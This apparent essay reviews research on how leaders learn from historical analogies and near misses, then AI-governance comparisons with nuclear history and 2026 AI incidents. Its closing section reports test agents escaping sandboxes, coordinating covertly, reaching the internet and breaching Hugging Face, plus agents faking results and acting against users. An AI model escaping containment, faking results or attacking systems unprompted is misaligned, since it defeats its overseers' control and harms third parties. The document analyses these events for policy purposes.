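The best-known experiment is in Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science undergraduates how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall and refugees fleeing in small boats. These details had no bearing on whether the United States should intervene, but students who read the first version recommended stronger action. They did not rate the crisis as any more like the Second World War than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the influence.

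With so few students, a few unusual answers could have changed the result. But Gilovich found a similar effect in people who made such judgments for a living. In his study, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. Both results fit Khong's view that superficial similarities draw people to an analogy.

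People reason more carefully once they have an analogy to work with. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, distinguish recalling a past event from matching its parts with those of the new event. Recall depends heavily on surface likeness, but people pay more attention to causes and roles when they match the parts. During the first two days of the Gulf War, in January 1991, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and then to name the closest match in the Second World War for President Bush and for each of four countries.

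Many participants knew too little to answer, and 41 could not find a match for Bush, the United States or both. Of the 42 whose answers the researchers could use, 21 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, and 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with a different country.

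In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Students who read mainly about Churchill and Britain usually matched Bush with Churchill, while those who read mainly about Roosevelt and American supplies usually chose Roosevelt. The other two histories were meant to make students match Bush with one country's leader and the United States with the other country, but mostly failed. Of the 50 students who gave clear answers, 88 per cent matched Bush with a leader and the United States with that leader's country.

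An adviser could therefore influence how a president understands an analogy without saying anything false. A president who compares his country to the Britain of 1940 may think it must fight at once, while one who compares it to the United States of 1940 might start by sending weapons. Spellman and Holyoak did not ask what Bush should do, so they did not test whether the choice of comparison changes the policy people favor.

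### Predictions and public support

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested whether a lesson from history changes what people expect to happen. Participants read that European leaders had caused the Second World War, either by treating Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or by being too lenient at Munich. They then read an invented news article in which the United States had taken either a hard or a conciliatory line in nuclear talks with Iran. If people apply the lesson, those who read about Versailles should worry more about the hard line, and those who read about Munich should worry more about conciliation.

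Among 132 students, most of them Belgian, the answers followed this pattern, mainly in the Versailles group. On a scale from −100 to 100, that group rated Iran's likely behaviour about 20 points better after a conciliatory policy than after a hard one. A repeat with 392 British adults did not show the pattern on average. They expected conciliation to produce results six or seven points better than a hard policy, whichever lesson they had read. Across their four experiments, Ghilani and colleagues found a very small effect, 0.08 standard deviations, which rose to 0.24 among people who knew less than average about the current situation.

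Analogies have a clearer effect on how the public judges a leader's policy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments on 4,444 Americans. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan in 2030 and the president proposes a strong military response. Everyone read about the same response, but only some read that the president had justified it by citing Munich. Other scenarios compared a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban missile crisis, and killings in Myanmar with the war in Bosnia.

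On average, an analogy added 7.4 percentage points to the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy. This appears to be the result The Strategist reported, not a second piece of evidence. The largest effect was on opinions of the president. The share who credited him with qualities such as competence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 points, while the share who expected the policy to succeed rose by 7.8 points. People may therefore take an analogy partly as a sign that the leader has thought about the problem.

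Most of these tests compared a president who used an analogy with one who gave no reason. A president who cited experts at the Defense and State Departments instead of Munich was about as persuasive as one who cited Munich. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), also concludes that analogies are no more effective than other reasoned arguments. In a real debate, an opponent can offer a rival analogy.

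Yehonatan Abramson, Dean Dulay, Pauline Jones and Anil Menon tested excerpts from real speeches in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky appealed to foreign audiences through their own history, citing the Second World War to Britons, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 to Americans, and the Holocaust to Germans and Israelis. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little.

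These newer experiments used students or members of the public. They are good evidence about how analogies persuade voters, but they do not settle whether a president who cites Munich is reasoning from it. Blair and colleagues recommend repeating their experiments with officials.

### What countries, leaders and investors learn from their own past

To test a lesson such as "neutrality keeps a small country safe", a researcher has to count the neutral countries that escaped war and those that did not, then do the same for countries with allies. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report on historical judgment for the US Department of Defense, observes that people who judge informally focus on cases where the two things they are interested in occurred together. They may remember the neutral country that was invaded and forget the allied country that was invaded too.

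Dan Reiter made a more systematic comparison in his 1994 study of small states' alliances after the two world wars. He expected governments to keep a policy that had worked in the last world war and change one that had failed. He tested this against the view that governments seek allies when they face a greater threat. Wartime experience predicted their choices well, while the level of threat made only a marginal difference. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, had stayed out of the Second World War and remained neutral after it. Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands had been neutral until Germany invaded them, and they joined NATO, as did Norway.

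Geography may explain part of this result. A country that is hard to invade, or of little use to an invader, is more likely to survive a war as a neutral and has less need of allies afterwards. Reiter's theory also fits less well with Sweden's application to join NATO in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, because neutrality had not failed Sweden in either world war. Either a large enough threat can override a country's own experience, or governments sometimes learn from what happens to other countries.

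In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam collected data on the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state and government who held office between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, or had been rebels. One explanation is that military service makes force seem a normal tool of policy, but leaders who have been in combat have also seen the harm it does.

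These are averages, and individual leaders can differ greatly from them. Anthony Eden won a medal in the trenches and lost two brothers in the First World War, yet he ordered the attack on Egypt in 1956. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of combat from the effect of traits leaders already had, because they did not enter combat at random.

The Vietnam draft lottery came close to a randomized experiment. In December 1969 the US government drew birth dates by lot to decide which young men it would call up first. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men first interviewed as high school students in 1965. Those with unlucky dates became more opposed to the war and more liberal than those with safe dates, whether or not they later served, and traces of the difference remained in the 1990s. Because chance decided who was at risk, earlier opinions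 cannot explain the result. This is unusually strong evidence that an event in early adulthood can change political beliefs, but it concerns a personal danger and comes mostly from men who had gone to college.

In *Depression Babies*, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock market returns. Those who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns, even after the researchers allowed for age, income and wealth. People gave extra weight to returns from their own lifetimes, even though anyone could look up returns for the past century.

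Malmendier and Nagel estimated how much each of those years counted:

weight of a year = (age in that year)^λ ÷ sum of the same quantity over all years since birth

If λ is zero, every year counts equally. They found that λ was somewhat above one, so recent years counted more than distant ones. With λ set to one for simplicity, last year's return makes up 8 per cent of a 25-year-old's experience and 4 per cent of a 50-year-old's. A crash affects young people most because they have fewer other years to compare it with. But for the 50-year-old, last year counts nearly two and a half times as much as the year they turned 20.

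This fits Jervis's claim that people learn more from an event when they know of few others, but not the idea that events in early adulthood keep their influence for life. The formula is not a decisive test of that idea, because its weights can only rise or fall steadily with age and cannot peak at 20. Investors also receive new returns every year, whereas a politician may go decades without another great war.

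### Why experience can also teach too little

Leaders who have lived through a disaster tend to expect another. But most people who face a rare danger have not yet seen it happen, and their experience can lead them to underestimate it.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 100 students several choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the probabilities. The others had to discover them by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked and watching the results, before making one choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, with the larger loss slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64 per cent of the students who read the probabilities, but only 28 per cent of those who sampled.

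The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, so they might have tried the risky option seven or eight times. A loss that occurs one time in ten has a 48 per cent chance of never appearing in seven tries. Many students had therefore never seen the large loss when they chose. They could have pressed the buttons more often, but a government cannot sample extra years to find out how often crises occur.

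Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of what happened before. The chance of ten quiet years is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If 100 leaders each face this risk for ten years, about 82 will see no disaster and may conclude that there is little to fear. The other 18 will see at least one, and if they judge only by their own ten years, they will put the yearly risk at 10 per cent or more, at least five times too high. Learning this way leads most of the leaders to underlearn and the rest to overlearn. Most of Jervis's best-known examples are people who, like the 18, had seen a disaster.

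Ten quiet years are also weak evidence that a risk is low. They are only about 2.3 times as likely with a yearly risk of 2 per cent as with one of 10 per cent. A leader who initially thought both figures equally likely should, after them, still give the higher one about a 30 per cent chance.

Reading history can have the opposite effect. Historians favour disasters as subjects, and *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* points out that dwelling on failures makes them easier to remember and so seem more common. A leader who studies past crises may overestimate a danger that colleagues ignore after ten quiet years in office.

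### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people often take a near miss as a sign that things are going well, even though it should help them learn about rare disasters by revealing a weakness.

In one study, students, NASA staff and employees of space contractors judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, he had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be in a position where it could still send back data. In a third, the spacecraft was in an unlucky position and was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. People rated him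 about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the loss.

A near miss can also change what people do next. In a computer simulation, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with only 13 per cent of the others. Both groups gave the correct risk when asked, so the near misses had made people more comfortable with a danger they still understood.

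Someone whose vehicle had survived several storms might be right to lower their estimate of the risk, because survival could be evidence that the vehicle is sturdy. This reasoning does not justify the decision of the participants in the simulation, because they accepted the 40 per cent figure and drove anyway.

The lesson people draw from a near miss depends partly on whether they notice how easily it could have ended in disaster. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) used imaginary hurricanes to study this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who read that their house had come through earlier storms unharmed were less inclined to buy insurance. The effect disappeared if the story included a reminder of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that crushed a neighbour's car.

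This may help explain why the Cuban missile crisis first made officials more confident and, decades later, made McNamara more alarmed.

### Do heads of government learn like students?

Compared with most experimental subjects, heads of government have more experience, stronger reasons to be right and advisers who can correct them. In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013), Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor reviewed research on how experienced decision-makers differ from novices. They found that people with experience in a field are less afraid of losses, think further ahead about what an opponent will do and make better use of rules of thumb. But experienced people also seem more prone to overconfidence.

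These skills often do not carry over to a new task. In one study that Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite, expert Go players easily beat novices at Go but did only slightly better at a related game on the same board. A leader who has managed one kind of crisis may likewise have little advantage in another, yet feel as confident as before.

The largest direct test of officials is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). It covers 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true about 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty in every answer. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the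 same surveys. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

The officials answered quickly, and most questions were about facts rather than decisions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also describes an analysis of 1,514 considered forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who had instead been too cautious. A government's written assessments may therefore be better than its officials' first impressions, but leaders in a crisis may have only first impressions.

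Experiments that put the same questions to officials and the public suggest that the two groups often react in the same direction. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences. Scholten and Zhirkov gave identical choices to ordinary Americans and State Department employees in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (2025), and found that the employees had stronger preferences about war and peace.

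Findings about how people notice similarities, trust their own experience and misjudge near misses probably apply to heads of government too. The size of the effects in leaders is much less certain, because a president has more at stake than a student reading a story in an experiment and can consult advisers. But if those advisers lived through the same events as the president, consulting them helps less than it seems to.

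### How Jervis's claims stand up

Later research gives Jervis's main claims uneven support:

| Claim | Later evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People use analogies without checking whether the likenesses matter. | Gilovich's students and coaches responded to irrelevant details. Spellman and Holyoak's students matched roles sensibly once they had the analogy. | Supported for choosing an analogy, less so for applying it |
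| First-hand experience teaches more than knowledge from others. | Investors gave extra weight to returns they had lived through. Leaders who had seen combat behaved differently from those who had only served. | Supported |
| Events early in adult life have the most influence. | The draft lottery left traces for decades, but investors gave more weight to recent years. | Mixed |
| Events with large consequences teach more than small ones. | Reiter showed that world wars mattered but did not compare them with smaller events. | Largely untested |
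| People who know few other events learn more from each one. | Young investors reacted most to new returns. Lessons had more effect on people who knew little about Iran. | Supported, but not for leaders |
| Governments repeat what worked and abandon what failed. | Small states' alliances after the world wars mostly followed this pattern. | Supported, with doubts about geography |

None of these studies contradicts Jervis's account of why people can learn too much from a dramatic event. But Hertwig and Dillon's work shows that people can learn too little from a run of quiet years or lucky escapes, which contradicts any general rule that they learn too much from experience.

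His claim that a lesson seems to confirm itself remains untested in leaders. To test it, researchers would have to follow officials over several years, record what they expected before each ambiguous event, and compare how officials with different formative events interpreted the same reports. The surveys of NATO officials suggest that many would agree to answer such questions, at least while they are studying at a military college and before they run a government.

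## 2023 to 2026: The past events used to think about AI

Leaders deciding about advanced AI have few earlier cases of the technology to learn from, so most of them borrow a precedent from elsewhere. Researchers at Cambridge have suggested 55 analogies for AI, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). The comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others, as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026). It can support very different policies, depending on which part of nuclear history a leader has in mind.

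### Leaders' own comparisons

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The signers included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

American officials have most often cited the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. Gibbons also quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Wright's department still runs laboratories that the original project founded, so the comparison also supported a larger role for his staff. President Trump has talked about AI as a race without naming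 a past event. Kluth quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

Other leaders have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not secretly making weapons. In 2023, Sam Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders proposed a similar body for the most powerful AI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) recount in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the same example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb.

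Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared the most powerful AI models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. He recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, according to a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* that Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site, published in Russian. Szilard is an ambiguous model because he helped start the American bomb project, out of fear that an enemy would build a bomb first, but had no say in how the bomb was used. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the American bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it had no effect.

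Comparisons with Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis come mostly from commentators. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, for example, wrote about Silicon Valley's fears in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026).

Most of these remarks were public, and an executive or official may choose a dramatic comparison to win attention or money. The evidence about Altman is better because he used the analogy in private, seven months before he and Elon Musk founded OpenAI. In May 2015 he asked Musk by email whether his own firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He reasoned that someone was going to build the technology and that it would be good if Google were not first. The email became public only through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's wish to beat Google might have led him to found OpenAI even without the analogy.

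### A race or an inspectorate

The Manhattan Project analogy implies a national race to be first, and the IAEA analogy implies international inspection. A leader reasoning from one or the other would perform Khong's six diagnostic tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | Manhattan Project | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An enemy may build a decisive weapon first. | Many countries want a useful technology that can also make weapons. |
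| Stakes | The enemy could dominate the world. | The weapons could spread and cause a catastrophe. |
| Prescription | Put money and scientists into one national programme. | Share the technology with countries that accept inspection. |
| Success | Likely, since the project produced a bomb in about three years. | Fairly likely, since only nine countries have the bomb. |
| Morality | It is right to beat a tyranny to the weapon. | It is fair to reward countries that give up weapons. |
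| Dangers | Losing the race. | A country that cheats in secret. |

A leader who says only that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons has not yet given a reason to choose either racing or inspection, because the stakes are enormous in both cases. How the leader defines AI matters far more. Someone who sees it as a weapon that a rival is about to acquire will regard inspection as a delay, while someone who sees it as a useful material that many parties hold will regard a race as reckless.

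Both columns also omit a danger specific to AI, which is that the winner of the race might not control what it builds. The companies saw this in the summer of 2026, when their models broke out of test environments. The winner of the race in 1945 did control what it had built, because an atomic bomb does not act on its own. Gibbons compares controlling AI with "surety", the US Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, and concludes that it is much harder to achieve for AI.

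The history of the Manhattan Project is weaker support for racing to build AI than the project's admirers suggest. By 1942, Germany had given up trying to build a bomb in time for the war. The Americans found strong evidence of this in late 1944 but continued the project. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

Whether a government should race also depends on what it thinks will happen if nobody stops. Kluth describes two models from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who is sure the other will not swerve does better by swerving. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better and finds it more frightening, because a miscalculation could kill everyone. Yet Chicken, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, gives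 a government a reason to slow down even if its rival does not. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject restraint by agreement altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

### Hatz's review of 43 studies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas.

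The first type of event is the early development of a powerful technology. Several studies examine the years just after 1945, when the great powers seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. The United States proposed this in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study concludes that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead. Citing Soviet atomic spying, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI project could not keep its key ideas secret for long, so it should not put off safety research until just before it succeeds.

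The second area is international security. Most of these scholars agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. Some still adapt ideas from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power's ability to sabotage its rivals' AI facilities deters them from seizing a decisive lead.

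The third area is international institutions, for which the IAEA is a frequent model. Most studies that discuss it stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, where researchers are more optimistic. They suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear power, under which an operator must show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit. One researcher also recommends that AI companies decide beforehand which events they must report.

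Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. In verification, for example, researchers noticed that inspectors can measure uranium but have no comparable way to measure software. They asked what else an AI developer needs that an inspector could count, and several settled on advanced computer chips.

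This is a good defence of how scholars use the analogy, but it applies less well to leaders. People can learn from the differences between two cases only if they look for them, and Khong found that policymakers under pressure tend to overlook them. An analogy that makes bold proposals respectable can also help bad ones, including a reckless race. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, so her sample favours authors who found the comparison worth pursuing.

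### Why AI may not be like the bomb

Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have taken many to China, and better software can partly make up for fewer chips. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

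Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade fuel. But an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, while anyone who has a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Inspectors who counted chips might therefore notice someone training a new model but miss the spread of an existing one. Governments have also had much less success controlling exports of software and data than of physical goods, according to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

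The third of Horowitz and Kahn's reasons is the most disputed. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept unproven. Many people who cite the Manhattan Project expect such an advantage. The two sides disagree more about the future of AI than about the history of the bomb, so listing similarities and differences between AI and the bomb will not settle the dispute.

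Their point about access needs updating. Gibbons notes that Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos 5 model only to trusted users, and that OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. Developers can withhold their best systems, but this doesn't limit access to models that are only slightly less capable, which are free to download.

Critics also object that private companies develop AI, while governments built the bomb. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, uses the same fact to argue for control in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He asks why a company may own something that its chief executive compares to nuclear material.

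Daalder has a point, because state control of nuclear technology was a political choice. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for the Manhattan Project, and in 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of fissionable material. Congress could make a similar choice about AI. The stronger objection to the analogy is that software is easy to copy, which Congress cannot change by law.

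### A flattering view of nuclear control

The *Foreign Affairs* article instead argues that people who want to copy nuclear control exaggerate how well it worked. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, which admirers credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and the IAEA's inspectors, but many countries stopped for other reasons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's and Syria's, and Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway.

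Giving the treaty all the credit assumes that it caused whatever came after it, which is one of the errors Jervis described. But these cases do not show that the treaty achieved nothing. American pressure may have worked better because most governments had already promised not to build weapons and to let inspectors check. The article is less careful about the Cuban missile crisis. It says that a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, but the only evidence is recollections that contradict each other.

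Critics of the analogy often add that AI has not had its Hiroshima, a catastrophe that would persuade governments to act. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the bombings of 1945, but the timing suggests a weaker link. The Baruch Plan failed while the bombings were still a recent memory, and the United States went on to build more than 30,000 warheads by the mid-1960s. The IAEA opened only in 1957. The hotline, the partial test ban and the non-proliferation treaty all came after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded. An AI disaster might likewise speed up the race, and governments might reach agreements without a disaster.

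### Precedents that leaders rarely cite

Few leaders mention a naval agreement or a quarrel over seismic stations, which is unsurprising if Reiter is right that people learn mainly from great wars and depressions. Yet these less dramatic cases are often closer to the practical problems of AI.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) starts from the test-ban talks of early 1963. The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The partial ban of that summer covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. For AI, this suggests starting with activities that outsiders can observe, such as building very large data centres, and accepting that the first agreement will leave much out.

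Klyman and Piliero recommend, as models for AI, several agreements that restrict what governments do with a technology rather than who may have it. In one of these, from 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to use cyberattacks to steal commercial secrets. The promise was hard to enforce, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Another, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their own developers. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda consider such supervision more urgent than a new international body.

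Klyman and Piliero's most promising example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of collisions and near collisions between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for operating close to one another and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres, but did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong. They suggest that governments could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of a large training run. The main difficulty is that a captain can see the other ship, but a government may not know what is happening in a foreign data centre, or even in one of its own companies, until someone reports it.

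## 2026: How political leaders are reading the first serious AI incidents

The first AI incidents to worry heads of government became public in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most occurred while companies were testing new models, and no one has reported much lasting damage from them. Leaders therefore had to decide how much to learn from events that were alarming mainly because of what they suggested about the future.

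### The July intrusion and other breaches

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the breach.

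OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Outside researchers later counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and about 700 that had joined the attack.

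According to the *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval published in Russian, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

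### The Chinese ship

An episode from that spring involved a greater risk of war. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a false intelligence report had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The intelligence report described a Chinese ship carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East.

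The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts how an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the report. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

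The story relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and the published accounts do not identify the real cargo. Still, given the four sources, it is reasonable to accept that a false report written with AI led the military to prepare an operation.

One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is much less certain, because it depends on how China would have responded. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China demanded an apology and did not get one, but no fighting followed. A surprise boarding by armed troops would have been more dangerous than an inspection China had agreed to. Still,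 the *Yinhe* case shows that a false report about a ship's cargo need not lead to war, and that American intelligence could make this mistake without AI.

The chatbot gave a wrong answer while acting within its instructions, and people believed it. The episode was a near miss, but of a different kind from the Hugging Face intrusion, and a rule that prevented one would do little to prevent the other.

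### What governments said and did

President Trump treated the incidents as a minor concern in a race with China. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the AI industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. According to an opinion piece on Common Dreams (2026), Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and that critics were raising things that would never happen. The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse.

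These views predated the incidents. In July 2025 Trump's AI coordinator had justified the government's AI plan as necessary to win the race, and in November 2025 an executive order compared the task to the Manhattan Project. Trump probably fitted the events of 2026 into what he already believed, as Jervis would expect. The government took limited action. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and federal officials and a senator opened inquiries into the companies.

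Some members of Congress drew the opposite lesson. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, mentions a House bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development. The bill appeared two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July attack. Its sponsors had probably already been working on it, so the attack may have helped them promote the idea rather than given it to them.

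Chinese officials emphasised the danger from American companies. In September the newsletter hegemon described a warning by China's minister of state security that American AI threatened Chinese infrastructure, and another by its internet regulator about models escaping their test environments. The incidents gave officials real evidence for these warnings. But this lesson also suited a government that wants to limit American dominance, and it left open whether Chinese models might behave the same way.

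In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced the channel before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

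The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must always take part in decisions about major military operations. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only of keeping AI under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government had explained how the rule would work.

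It is unclear whether the presidents were drawing on the incident with the Chinese ship when they agreed to the new rule. The rule came after the incident, but nobody has quoted either man linking the two, and Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The rule would not have prevented the incident, because humans made every decision about the ship. They nearly made the wrong one because they trusted the report.

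The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the incidents. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. It defines these mainly by their consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Many near misses would fall outside that definition, and the act does not cover military uses of AI. The EU could show that it had learned from the 2026 incidents by requiring companies to report escapes that did no harm.

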